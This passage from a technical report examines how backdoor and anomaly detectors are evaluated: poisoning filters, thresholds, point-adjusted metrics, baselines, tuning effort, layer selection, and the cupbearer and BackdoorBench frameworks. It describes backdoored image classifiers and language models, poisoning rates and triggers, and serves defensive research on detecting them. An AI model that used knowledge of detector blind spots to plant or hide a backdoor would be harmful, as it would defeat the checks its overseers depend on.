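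A filter for training data can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it finds 180 of 200 poisoned examples, its true-positive rate is 90%, but the remaining 20 may still be enough to plant the backdoor. In the experiment with language-model adapters described earlier, an adapter trained on 20 poisoned examples produced the attacker's behaviour up to 53% of the time. Abad and colleagues tested Tran and colleagues' filter and found that it often preserved clean accuracy but left attack success high. Readers can't tell from clean accuracy and attack success alone whether the filter missed most of the poisoned examples or found most of them and left enough to plant the backdoor.

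Evaluators can compare data filters with run-time detectors by running each as part of a complete defence. For a data filter, they remove the flagged examples, retrain the network and measure attack success and clean accuracy. For a run-time detector, they count the triggered inputs that get past the detector and activate the backdoor. If a backdoor works on 95% of triggered inputs and the detector blocks 80% of those, 19% of attacks succeed. Ordinary inputs that the detector blocks by mistake count against it, much as lost accuracy counts against a repair method. These results hold only for the threshold used.

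### Setting the threshold without the test labels

A defender has to choose the threshold before knowing which cases are anomalous. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) lists nine earlier methods for identifying poisoned training examples. Six need a threshold that the user sets by rule of thumb or from knowledge of the poisoning rate, which a real user is unlikely to have. The other three need clean data. Evaluators can compute AUROC without choosing a threshold, so it doesn't measure how well a method would work if the user chose a bad one.

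Choosing the threshold with the test labels makes a detector look better than it is. A common measure for a single threshold is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, or 2PR/(P + R). In the seven-input example from the start of the report, precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3 at the original Mahalanobis threshold of 2. Anyone who could see the labels would raise the threshold to 2.5, which removes the one false alarm, and report an F1 of 0.80. The gain would vary between detectors, so it could change their ranking.

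Evaluators can instead choose a threshold without using test labels, by setting aside some trusted inputs and picking the threshold that flags, say, 1% of them. This works only if the normal inputs the detector sees in use resemble the trusted ones. If trusted scores follow a bell curve and normal test scores are half a standard deviation higher on average, the real false-positive rate is 3.4%, and with a shift of one standard deviation it is 9.2%. The quirky-model tasks could easily produce such a shift, because their trusted questions are easy and their test questions are hard. Evaluators should therefore report both the target false-positive rate and the rate the detector had on the test set. Reading a true-positive rate off the ROC curve at exactly 1% false positives doesn't test whether a threshold set on trusted inputs still holds, because finding that point requires knowing which test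 cases are normal.

### Point adjustment, a metric that created progress

The clearest case of a metric producing false progress comes from time-series anomaly detection. Here an anomaly usually lasts for a stretch of consecutive time steps, known as a segment, and the detector scores every step. In 2018, Xu and colleagues introduced a scoring rule called point adjustment, which many later papers adopted. It works as follows:

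1. Apply a threshold to the scores, so that each time step is either flagged or not.
2. Look at each true anomalous segment. If the detector flagged at least one step in it, mark the whole segment as flagged.
3. Leave the normal steps as they are.
4. Calculate precision, recall and F1 from the adjusted flags.

The reasoning was that one alert during a fault is enough for an operator to act. But the adjustment increases the number of correct detections without changing the number of false alarms, so it can only raise the score. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which it raised the F1 of one set of predictions from 0.32 to 0.85.

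Long segments let random guessing exploit this rule. Suppose that a program flags each time step with probability q, regardless of the data, and that the series has one anomalous segment of L steps. The chance of hitting the segment at least once, which is also the expected recall after adjustment, is

R = 1 − (1 − q)ᴸ

With q = 1% and L = 500, this is 99.3%, although the program flagged only about five of the 500 steps. If the segment makes up 5% of the series, precision is about 84%, because the adjustment counts nearly 500 steps as correct against 95 false alarms, and F1 is about 0.91. Without adjustment, recall is 1%, precision is 5% and F1 is below 0.02. With a segment of 5,000 steps in a proportionally longer series, the program could reach an adjusted F1 of almost 0.99 by flagging only 0.1% of steps.

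Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, using five popular datasets from water systems, spacecraft and computer servers. They compared random scores with seven published detectors, using the best threshold for each. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Dataset | Random, adjusted | Best published, adjusted | Random, unadjusted | Best published, unadjusted |
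|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.810 |
| WADI (water distribution) | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.570 |
| MSL (spacecraft) | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| SMAP (spacecraft) | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.333 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.529 |

Random scores beat all seven detectors on four of the five datasets. The exception was SMD, whose segments average only 90 steps, too short for random flags to hit reliably. The adjusted scores also predicted the unadjusted ones poorly. On SWaT, the rank correlation between them was 0.07, which is close to no relation.

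On MSL, the best unadjusted score was barely above random, although published adjusted scores above 0.9 suggested that detectors had nearly solved the dataset. Kim and colleagues got a slightly higher unadjusted score, 0.239, without a trained model, by using the size of the recent sensor readings as the anomaly score.

Backdoor inputs normally have no time order, so this exact rule rarely applies to them. A similar problem could arise if a detector scores each token of a long document and the evaluator counts the document as caught after one flag. The evaluator would then have to apply the same rule to clean documents, counting a single flag as a false alarm for the whole document.

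### What replaced it

Kim and colleagues proposed adjusting a segment only if the detector flags more than K% of it. They suggested varying K from 0 to 100 and taking the area under the resulting F1 curve. On SWaT, a trained model got 0.88 by this measure, and random anomaly scores got 0.41.

The TSB-AD benchmark, which Liu and Paparrizos (2024) introduced in *The Elephant in the Room*, ranks detectors by a different measure, VUS-PR (VUS stands for "volume under the surface"). VUS-PR extends the area under the precision-recall curve by allowing some tolerance around the edges of each anomaly and averaging over a range of tolerances, so a slightly late alarm still gets credit. Liu and Paparrizos preferred it partly because AUROC can overstate a detector's performance when anomalies are rare. In one of their examples, a detector missed two anomalies but still had an AUROC of 0.97.

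Papers from 2026 such as *No Scale Left Behind* rank methods by VUS-PR and report other measures, including adjusted F1, as supplements. VUS-PR scores look far less impressive. The best mean was 0.48 in the published results that *LEAP* (2026) collected for the multivariate part of TSB-AD. *PaAno* reports six measures rather than relying mainly on one, on the grounds that a reliable evaluation needs several that complement each other.

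Most evidence that the replacements work came from the people who proposed them. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested them independently by measuring how often detectors with no skill reach 90% of the best score among six real detectors. A single random attempt did so on at most 11% of the 250 series in the UCR archive under any of the replacement metrics tested. When Lyu kept the best of 41 attempts on each series, the success rate rose to 60% under VUS-ROC, which applies the same tolerance to the ROC curve, but only to 8% under VUS-PR.

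The difference comes from how random scores behave when a series has one short anomaly. Their AUROC varies widely around 0.5 because a single segment may rank high or low by chance, so the best of 41 attempts can look excellent. Their precision-recall area stays close to the share of anomalous steps, a median of 0.34% in this archive, so picking the best attempt raises it little. This protection is incomplete, since random attempts succeeded under VUS-PR on 25% of series in another benchmark, NAB. Backdoor tests with very few anomalies are open to the same inflation if researchers try many seeds and publish the best AUROC.

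### Averages over tasks

Anyone comparing detectors on several tasks must also choose how to combine the scores. The mean can be far from the detector's score on every task. On the quirky Llama models, the Mahalanobis detector's published average AUROC was 0.74, but of the nine question sets in the earlier table, it scored at least 0.96 on four and at most 0.54 on the other five.

The next table shows three invented detectors on five tasks.

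| Detector | Tasks 1 to 3 | Tasks 4 and 5 | Mean | Worst | Mean rank, C and D only | Mean rank, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.60 | – | 2.6 |

C and D tie on the mean. D has the better worst-case score, which is the natural metric if an attacker can pick the kind of backdoor. But that score depends on a single task, so a task with flipped labels, such as SciQ, could decide the comparison. The worst-case score also falls as tasks are added, even when the detector is equally good at all of them. With ten such tasks and independent random errors, the lowest score is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the true value.

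Ranking detectors on each task keeps tasks with unusually large score gaps from dominating the comparison, and it allows standard significance tests. *VUS* (2025), for instance, applies the Friedman test, which compares methods by their ranks, to results on 250 time series. But a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.5. Ranks also depend on which other detectors are included. For example, detector C can rank above detector D when only those two are compared, but fall behind D when detector E is added, even if E is worse than D on every task.

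*Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports both mean VUS-PR and mean rank. It averages VUS-PR over individual series and rank over datasets, so the two metrics also differ in weighting. Some datasets contain far more series than others, so Liu and Paparrizos sampled from the univariate collections to stop the largest from dominating the average. A backdoor benchmark with 500 models poisoned by BadNets and 20 by a subtler attack would need a similar correction, or a separate average for each attack.

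A table with every task's score avoids most of these problems and lets readers calculate the summary they want, but it should include failures. If a method crashes or runs out of time on the hardest tasks, averaging only the tasks it finished inflates its score, while counting the failures as zero mixes up speed with detection. In some of its tables, *No Scale Left Behind* lists coverage, the share of files for which each method produced a valid set of scores. To compare two detectors directly, the evaluator can use only the tasks that both completed and list the rest separately.

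## Baselines, tuning effort and what each detector is allowed to know

A comparison between two detectors can be unfair even if it uses the same tasks and metric for both. One may have received more information, or its developers may have tried fifty settings for it and only one for the other. A fair baseline runs on the same task as the new detector, with the same information and tuning effort.

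### What each detector knows

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) sorts backdoor detectors by what they need. Some need the inputs that arrive once a model is in use, some the whole training set, some a collection of clean and backdoored reference models, and many need the weights. The paper considers a developer who has only a few clean inputs and one model, which the developer can run but not inspect. It names just two earlier detectors that work under these conditions, AEVA and B3D.

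DeBackdoor starts from a random trigger, changes it gradually, and mostly keeps the changes that raise the attack success rate. Popovic and colleagues report that it outperformed AEVA and B3D, and also detectors with more access. But its developers gave it several general types of trigger to search, such as patches, filters and warping. The attacks in the tests were largely of these types, while AEVA and B3D focus on patches. Part of DeBackdoor's lead may therefore come from the information about trigger types built into its search.

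Detectors can differ in their access to:

- clean data, which show what normal behaviour looks like;
- examples or descriptions of the attack;
- reference models, which show how backdoored models tend to differ from clean ones;
- the model's weights and activations, or only its outputs;
- the unlabelled test batch, in which many anomalies of one kind can stand out together.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a layer has 100 independent units, each with a standard deviation of 1 on normal inputs, and the trigger shifts the activations by 3 in one direction. Each detector in the table measures the distance from the normal average, but only in the directions that its available information gives reason to examine.

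| What the detector knows | Directions it examines | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about normal activations | none, so it guesses | 0.50 |
| Clean data | all 100 | 0.67 |
| Clean data, and reference models that narrow the search | 10 | 0.86 |
| Clean data, and enough examples of the attack to find the direction | 1 | 0.97 |

The last three rows use the same anomaly and the same formula, but their scores differ because every irrelevant direction adds noise to the distance.

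Extra information can make a real detector worse, although an ideal detector would ignore what it didn't need. On Mistral, Johnston and colleagues tested three detectors that had access to the unlabelled test batch. The quantum entropy score averaged 0.936, but the other two averaged 0.828 and 0.778, below the 0.852 of the best detector that used only trusted data.

Detectors can gain information from preprocessing or pre-training that is easy to overlook. The experiments in *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) rescale each time series using statistics from the whole series, including the part the detector has to judge. This is legitimate in an offline test, which is how the paper describes its own, but it would give an unfair advantage over a detector that had to work online. Models pre-trained on large public collections raise a similar problem, since their training data may include the test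 data. Liu and Paparrizos point out that MOMENT, a pre-trained time-series model in their comparison, had anomaly-detection datasets in its training data.

Grouping detectors by what they can access makes a results table much easier to interpret. A detector that outperforms others despite having less access probably uses a useful method, but one with more access may do better only because of that access.

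### Five baselines

Some baselines are cheap enough to include in almost any comparison of detectors that judge individual inputs.

| Baseline | How it scores an input | What it means if a new method does no better |
|---|---|---|
| Random score | with a random number | there is no evidence that the method detects anything |
| Input-only detector | by its words or pixels, without running the model | the result doesn't show that the method uses the model's reasoning |
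| Mahalanobis distance | by its activations' distance from the trusted mean | the method's extra complexity has gained nothing over a mean and a covariance |
| Local outlier factor | by how isolated its activations are from trusted neighbours | the method has gained nothing over a simple comparison with neighbours |
| Supervised probe | with a classifier trained on labelled activations | nothing is wrong, because the probe is meant as a ceiling |

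Random scores can also reveal a flawed metric, as they did with point adjustment. Kim and colleagues also tried a slightly stronger baseline, an untrained model, and its results were comparable to those of existing methods. If a detector contains a neural network, an untrained copy is therefore a useful second baseline.

The input-only baseline should have the same information as the method it is compared with. If the method learns only from trusted prompts, so should the baseline, for example by flagging words that never occur in those prompts. If the two perform equally well, the task can't show whether the method detects unusual processing or responds only to the words in the prompt.

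Johnston and colleagues tested several detectors that didn't beat simple baselines. One rephrased each question and measured how much the model's answer shifted. On Mistral its average AUROC was 0.506, no better than a random score. Another used a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements. It averaged 0.642, which is better than chance but below the 0.816 average for Mahalanobis distance on activations. On Llama, the team trained a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes activations into a simpler distribution, and computed the Mahalanobis distance on its output. This scored 0.737, compared with 0.741 without the flow. Attribution methods didn't consistently beat the activation-only baselines either.

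Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor often agree, but they can fail in different ways. Suppose the trusted activations form two tight clusters, around −5 and 5 on a single unit. Their mean is 0, so an anomalous input at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0 and is scored as the most normal input possible. Local outlier factor would flag it, because it has no close neighbours and the trusted points do. A new method that beats only Mahalanobis distance on such data may be better only because it accounts for the two clusters.

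The supervised probe uses labels that the other detectors don't have, so it belongs in a separate row of any results table. Its lead over the best unsupervised detector is a rough estimate of how much unsupervised detectors could still improve. If an unsupervised detector beats the probe, the probe may have been trained on too few labelled examples or on the wrong layer.

### Whether elaborate methods beat simple ones

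Two large studies of general anomaly detection tested many methods under common conditions. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) ran 30 methods on 57 tabular datasets, where each row is a case and each column a feature. Fourteen methods used no labels, seven used some and nine were fully supervised. The study trained each method on 70% of the data, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this three times. Every method used the default settings from its original paper. The study ran 98,436 experiments in total.

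None of the 14 unsupervised methods was statistically better than the rest. Two deep-learning methods, DeepSVDD and DAGMM, did worse than simpler ones. Han and colleagues suggest that deep-learning methods are harder to train and tune without labels. However, they ran every method with its default settings, so we can't tell from their results whether the methods or the settings caused the poor performance.

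Having some labels mattered more than the choice of unsupervised method. With labels for just 1% of the anomalies in the training data, most semi-supervised methods beat the best unsupervised one. Most fully supervised methods needed labels for 10% to do the same. But when the researchers generated anomalies of a single type, an unsupervised method suited to that type often beat methods that used labels. For example, local outlier factor was the best unsupervised method for anomalies that differ only from their immediate neighbourhood, and it beat most methods that used labels. A few labelled examples may not represent such varied anomalies well. For the same reason, a probe trained on a handful of triggered inputs is a poor estimate of the best performance a detector could reach.

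Ten of the tabular datasets in *ADBench* are close to backdoor detection because their columns are a pre-trained network's activations on images or text. However, the benchmark's unsupervised methods learn from data that contain anomalies, and duplicating those anomalies up to six times lowered the methods' median AUROC by 16%. An online backdoor detector that learns only from clean inputs would not have this problem, so *ADBench*'s rankings may not apply to it.

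Liu and Paparrizos compared 40 methods on the 1,070 time series of TSB-AD: 25 statistical, 10 based on neural networks, and 5 based on large pre-trained models. Unlike *ADBench*, this study tuned every method. On series with a single variable, Sub-PCA came first, and more than half of the top 12 methods were statistical. Sub-PCA looks for short stretches that don't fit the main patterns of variation in the series. Neural networks did better on series with several variables, where a simple convolutional network came first in the published ranking (the paper's text puts it second) and plain PCA was also near the top.

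This weakens the explanation that deep methods lose in *ADBench* only because nobody has tuned them. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because the two studies use different data and largely different methods. The choice of series may also have helped established detectors. To enlarge the collection, Liu and Paparrizos split some recordings into single channels and selected channels partly by how well existing detectors did on them.

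Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 mostly support a qualified version of these findings. *TAB* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 methods on 1,635 single-variable series and 40 methods on 29 datasets with several variables. Methods without deep learning were strong on the single-variable series, where k-means clustering was among the best. Deep learning and classical machine learning both did well on the datasets with several variables. Large pre-trained models were relatively poor overall, but did better on isolated anomalous points than on long anomalous stretches, as in TSB-AD.

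Results on tabular data are similar. *ICLAD* (2026) reports that deep models did not consistently outperform strong classical baselines in earlier studies, and *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) still counts local outlier factor and three other old methods as competitive. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) calls for every future time-series evaluation to include linear models, and for new benchmarks complex enough to reveal any real advantage of deep learning.

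Such an advantage may exist. *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) found that deep models predicted complex series better than classical ones, but on a simple record of server load all the models were about equally accurate and the classical ones trained 60 times faster. These results mainly concern forecasting error, so they are indirect evidence about detection. A detector that performs well on one dataset may also fail on another, according to Liu, Lee and Paparrizos in *TSB-AutoAD*.

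None of these studies tested backdoor detectors, but they make it unsafe to assume that a more complex detector is better. The results on quirky models support this conclusion. A new method should have to beat well-tuned simple ones on many tasks before anyone concludes that its added complexity helps.

### Default settings or tuned ones

Using default settings treats every method alike and requires no tuning or labels. Both *ADBench* and the backdoor survey by Abad and colleagues used defaults. But developers choose defaults with particular data in mind, so testing with defaults partly measures how closely the new data resemble those data.

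Tuning each method removes this disadvantage but takes much more work. Liu and Paparrizos listed settings for each method from its original paper or code. For local outlier factor, they combined five numbers of neighbours with three distance measures to get 15 versions. The 40 methods had over 450 versions in total. They set aside 15% of the data from each dataset for tuning, picked the best version of each method on that portion, and tested only that version on the rest. *No Scale Left Behind* explains that TSB-AD provides fixed lists of files for tuning and testing, so later researchers can use the same split.

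Unless the tuning data is kept separate from the test data, researchers may tune on the test labels. Qiu and colleagues found that some time-series papers take their validation data from the test set, while others take it from the training set. They also found that even batch size can change the test, because some code discards the last incomplete batch, so methods with different batch sizes are evaluated on different amounts of data.

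A third option is to average over settings. *MacrOData* (2026), a comparison on 2,446 datasets, reports the mean and standard deviation across a range of settings for most classical and deep methods. The mean estimates how well a method would do if a user picked one of those settings at random. Averaging penalises methods whose settings include some bad choices, even if anyone could have avoided them, but it doesn't penalise pre-trained models that need no tuning.

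The table gives invented AUROCs for two detectors with three settings each.

| Detector | Default | Second setting | Third setting | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| G | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

F wins by 0.10 with default settings and by 0.05 on average, but G wins by 0.08 when both are tuned. Which detector is better in practice depends on whether a user could find G's third setting. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) measures this kind of sensitivity by comparing a method's results under the best setting for each dataset with its results under one setting shared by all datasets. If the gap is large, a user without labels may not be able to reach the method's best scores.

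Mixing these rules makes the results hard to interpret. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), which covers more than 1,500 datasets, reports an average over many settings for the fast classical baselines but only the default setting for the slower deep ones. This is an understandable way to save time, but it could help or hurt a deep method, depending on whether its default is better than its average.

A reasonable compromise is to give every method, including the baselines, the same stated tuning budget on separate validation tasks. For each method, researchers choose the setting with the best average score on those tasks, then fix it before running the test. They should also publish each method's score with its default settings, so readers can see how much the tuning contributed.

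Equal tuning effort can mean an equal number of trials or equal computing time, and either definition can favor some detectors over others. Fifteen trials may cover every sensible setting of local outlier factor, but a detector with eight settings and three options for each has 6,561 combinations. Equal computing time allows a fast method far more trials than a slow one. Reporting both the number of trials and the computing time lets readers judge whether the comparison is fair.

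Tuning on the validation tasks also gives a detector information about the attack. TSB-AD takes its tuning data from the same datasets as its test data, which suits a user who has labelled anomalies from the same source. A defender looking for an unknown backdoor has no such examples. The validation tasks for backdoor detectors should therefore use different types of trigger from the test tasks, and different base models where possible.

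### Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores

The choice of layer is a hard case because it seldom looks like tuning. A detector that works on activations produces a score at every layer, and a researcher can easily plot AUROC against layer and report the peak, which means using the test labels to choose the layer.

Part of the inflation is luck. With m normal and n anomalous test inputs, the AUROC of a useless detector varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

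√[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)]

With 100 normal and 100 anomalous inputs, the AUROC of a detector that performs at chance has a standard deviation of about 0.041. If none of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B detected anything and their scores were independent, the best layer's AUROC would still average about 0.585, which is about 2.07 standard deviations above chance. In practice, neighbouring layers give similar scores. If the correlation between any two layers were 0.75, the expected peak would fall to about 0.54. With 1,000 inputs of each kind and independent layers, it would be 0.527.

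More test data cannot remove the rest of the inflation, because some layers do reveal a given anomaly better than others and the researcher uses the labels to choose among them. Johnston and colleagues list two results for most detectors on each question set, one from scores combined across layers and one from a "best" layer. They describe the second as the highest score at any layer, but the layer is the same for every question set and sometimes does worse than the combination. They apparently chose one layer for each detector by its average score on the test data. The table averages their results on Llama over all ten question sets.

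| Detector on Llama | Layers combined | "Best" option | Option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.762 | layers combined |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 | 0.769 | layer 10 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.730 | 0.741 | layer 16 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.639 | 0.712 | layer 31 |

Choosing a layer moves Mahalanobis distance on activations from second place to first. If a layer is chosen only for the attribution version, it trails the activation version by 0.029 instead of 0.102. The published averages for these four detectors avoid this problem because they use the combined scores.

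Two-thirds of the attribution detector's gain comes from the Sentiment questions, where its AUROC is 0.322 with the layers combined and 0.809 at layer 31. The choice of layers can therefore make the same detector look worse than chance or fairly good on the same data. Choosing between these two options separately for each of the ten question sets would raise the average further, to 0.725.

A fairer procedure is to choose the layer on nine question sets, test it on the tenth, and repeat this with each set left out in turn. If the only options are the combined score and layer 31, layer 31 is chosen every time, so the average stays at 0.712. Some of the gain may therefore be real. But layer 31 was apparently first picked by searching all the layers on all ten sets, so a proper test would have to repeat that whole search each time without the left-out set.

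## How modular evaluation frameworks work

Giving every detector the same tasks, information and tuning budget takes a lot of code, and most research teams write their own. A modular framework splits this code into tasks and detectors that connect through a standard interface. Researchers can run any detector written for this interface on every task in the framework, including tasks added later.

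### The arithmetic of a shared interface

An interface specifies what one piece of code passes to another and what it gets back. Without a shared interface, researchers comparing n detectors on m tasks may need separate code for each pairing to load the model, convert the data and calculate a score, for a total of up to m × n pieces. With a shared interface, they need only m + n pieces to get the same m × n results. For 10 tasks and 12 detectors, that is 22 pieces of code instead of up to 120. Adding a thirteenth detector takes one more piece and produces 10 more results.

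A modular framework saves little effort at first. Two tasks and two detectors take four pieces of code with or without it, and someone also has to design the interface. The framework therefore saves effort only after several people have contributed to it, which makes it hard to start one.

The formula counts only the code to be written, and each of the m × n results still needs its own run. An error in one task affects n results, an error in one detector affects m, and an error in the shared scoring code affects all of them. Teams that share code may all get the same wrong answer, whereas teams that write their own usually make different mistakes, so a disagreement between their results can reveal a problem. However, more people read shared code and might notice an error in it.

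### cupbearer, step by step

*cupbearer*, by Erik Jenner and collaborators, is a modular framework of this kind for mechanistic anomaly detection, written in Python. The developers built it mainly so that researchers could add a task or detector with little work and test it against those already in the library.

A cupbearer task has the parts listed in Jenner's post with Rehnberg and Daniels: a model, trusted inputs and untrusted inputs. The developer guide, *High-level structure of cupbearer*, explains that a contributor can extend the `Task` class or write a function that returns a `Task` object. The data can be in the standard format of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The model has to go through cupbearer's own models package, because many detectors need activations and the package provides a consistent way to get them. Adding a new type of network therefore takes extra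 work.

Detectors have a matching class called `AnomalyDetector`. Two scripts work with every combination of task and detector: `train_detector` fits a detector to a task and saves it, and `eval_detector` tests a saved detector on a task. Most tasks also need their own script to train the model that the detector will examine, so adding a task is often more work than adding a detector.

The documentation for *cupbearer* 0.0.1, an early release, goes through an example with handwritten digits:

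1. Train a small classifier on MNIST with a backdoor. The trigger is a white pixel in the top left corner, and the classifier learns to label any image with that pixel as a zero.
2. Run `train_detector` with the Mahalanobis detector. The script loads the saved classifier, works out which dataset it was trained on, and fits the detector to clean images.
3. Run `eval_detector`, which tests the detector on a mixture of clean and triggered images and saves the results.

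In the second step, the user has to specify the trigger again, even though the detector trains only on clean images. The documentation describes this as an artefact of the implementation. It does no harm in the example, but a safer interface would keep the trigger out of the training step so that no detector could use it by accident.

A user can also keep the trained detector and change the test trigger, for instance to random noise. The classifier never learned to respond to noise, so the noise should not activate the backdoor. If the detector still flags the noisy images, it may be reacting to how unusual they look. This version of the control experiments described earlier requires changing only one option in one command. The control is imperfect because heavy noise can also change how a network processes an image.

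To add a detector, a contributor only has to write code that learns from the trusted inputs and code that scores new inputs, because the shared scripts handle all the other steps.

### The library's condition

According to its README, *cupbearer* has "currently not that many" ready-made tasks and detectors. This seriously limits its usefulness, because the benefit of a framework depends on the number of tasks multiplied by the number of detectors. For example, if a framework had three of each, someone who added a fourth detector would get results on three tasks and have only three other detectors to compare it with.

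The library also seems to have become less active. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the *cupbearer* repository was created in March 2023 and its last recorded change was on 9 January 2025. The index last checked the repository in August 2025, so later changes would not appear. It lists 22 stars (bookmarks), 11 forks (copies that others can develop) and 8 open issues. NAISS, the Swedish organisation for academic supercomputing, had granted Viktor Rehnberg computing time from October 2023 to November 2024, mainly to develop this benchmark. The last recorded change came about ten weeks after the grant ended, which may be a coincidence, but small research frameworks often depend on a few people with temporary funding.

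The cupbearer library changed a great deal while it was active. The early release used PyTorch only to load data and apparently ran its networks in JAX, a different machine-learning library. The later developer guide is written for PyTorch models. Scripts that users once ran from a terminal became Python functions. According to the guide, the developers will probably replace the library's own model class with standard PyTorch models. A detector written for one version may therefore fail on another, and according to the README, the copy in Python's public package index is often out of date. If a paper names cupbearer but not the version it used, readers can't be sure which code produced its results.

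EleutherAI used a fork of the main library for its experiments on quirky models. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, the LessWrong summary, thanks Jenner for code and links to the fork's `attribution_detector` branch. EleutherAI warned that this code "may presently be difficult to use". Unless someone merges a fork back into the main library, users of that library don't get the fork's new detectors, and later corrections to the library don't reach people using the fork.

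Two papers could also both report a score on "SciQ" but have used different questions. EleutherAI, for example, used an alternative version provided by Jenner, which had additional examples and included the supporting text for every question.

### BackdoorBench

BackdoorBench is a much larger project for image classifiers. Wu and colleagues introduced it in 2022 with 8 attacks and 9 defences. The 2024 version has 20 attacks and 32 defences, so the number of methods roughly tripled while the number of possible pairings grew almost ninefold, from 72 to 640.

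The code has four modules:

- The input module supplies clean data and a network architecture.
- The attack module either poisons the dataset or, if the attacker controls training, returns a backdoored model and the trigger.
- The defence module takes a poisoned dataset, or a backdoored model with a small set of clean examples. Depending on the method, it looks for poisoned examples, judges the model, finds the neurons responsible, or tries to remove or prevent the backdoor.
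- The evaluation and analysis module calculates the metrics and provides tools for examining the result, such as maps of the pixels that most influenced a prediction.

A standard protocol runs these steps in order. Users can run only an attack, only a defence, or one against the other.

The evaluation module reports attack success rate, clean accuracy and robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their original class. Robust accuracy can distinguish between defences that have the same attack success rate. Suppose two defences both reduce attack success to 2%, but robust accuracy is 90% after the first and 10% after the second. The first has restored most of the correct predictions, while the second has mostly replaced the attacker's label with other wrong labels.

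#### The 8,000 evaluations

For the 2022 paper, Wu and colleagues ran each of the 8 attacks against each of the 9 defences and once with no defence, which makes 8 × (9 + 1) = 80 combinations. They repeated these at 5 poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 10%, with 5 network architectures and 4 datasets:

80 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 8,000

Of these, 800 measure an attack alone and 7,200 measure a defence.

The paper sometimes says "up to" 8,000 evaluations, and one likely reason is that some combinations are impossible. Like Narcissus, the label-consistent attack can alter only images from the target class, which make up 1% of the CIFAR-100 training set and 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet's. The attack therefore cannot poison 5% or 10% of CIFAR-100, or 1%, 5% or 10% of Tiny ImageNet. With 5 architectures and 10 runs for each, that rules out 250 evaluations.

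Such a grid is useful mainly because researchers can change one factor while holding the others fixed. By doing this, Wu and colleagues found that raising the poisoning rate can make some defences more effective.

However, holding everything fixed can produce models that few people would use. To measure the effects of attacks and defences fairly, the 2022 study used only basic training, without standard improvements such as data augmentation (training on slightly altered copies of the images). On clean CIFAR-10 images, the network PreAct-ResNet18 reached an accuracy of 93.90%, but EfficientNet-B3 reached only 64.69%. The results for EfficientNet-B3 therefore describe a classifier that gets about a third of clean images wrong.

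A framework can make it easy to request a comparison that would take too long to complete. Running the same grid with the 2024 collection, for example, would require 66,000 evaluations, or about 11 years of computing time at the average speed of the experiments by Abad and colleagues.

#### A large study that reused it

Other teams have used the toolkit for their own comparisons. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei et al., 2024) tested 16 defences in 288 attack scenarios, which combined 8 attacks, 3 datasets, 4 architectures and 3 poisoning rates. The study ran 122,236 experiments, about 27 for each defence in each scenario. Most of the newer methods did not improve much on two well-known older ones, which agrees with the results from general anomaly detection. However, the study covers methods that repair models, so its ranking does not apply to detectors.

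### When a detector has to fit a repair benchmark

All nine of the original BackdoorBench defences, including those that start with detection, end by trying to remove or prevent the backdoor. This lets the framework compare very different methods by attack success and clean accuracy. A detector that only scores inputs doesn't produce a repaired model, so its scores must be used to produce one before it can be compared in the same way.

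Keenan and colleagues had to make one when they tested their detector on BackdoorBench. The framework saved them a great deal of work, because it came with backdoored models and results for 15 defences. They compared their method with seven of the strongest. To put detectors and repair methods on one scale, they used the Defense Effectiveness Rating, or DER. If ΔASR is the fall in attack success and ΔAcc the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions, then

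DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔAcc) + 1] / 2

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that stops a fully successful attack without losing any accuracy scores 1. Keenan and colleagues count any input the detector rejects as one the model got wrong. Rejecting a triggered image therefore lowers attack success, and rejecting a clean image that the model would have classified correctly lowers clean accuracy.

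With this rule, we can calculate the score of a useless detector that rejects everything. Attack success and clean accuracy both fall to zero, so if the attack always succeeded without the detector, the DER is 1 minus half the original accuracy. The score is therefore higher for less accurate classifiers. The table uses the accuracies that Wu and colleagues reported for PreAct-ResNet18, the architecture Keenan and colleagues also tested.

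| Dataset | Original accuracy | DER if every input is rejected | Best of seven earlier methods | Keenan and colleagues, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.9% | 0.53 | 0.931 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.5% | 0.65 | 0.878 | 0.919 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.5% | 0.51 | 0.896 | 0.939 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.3% | 0.71 | 0.863 | 0.914 |

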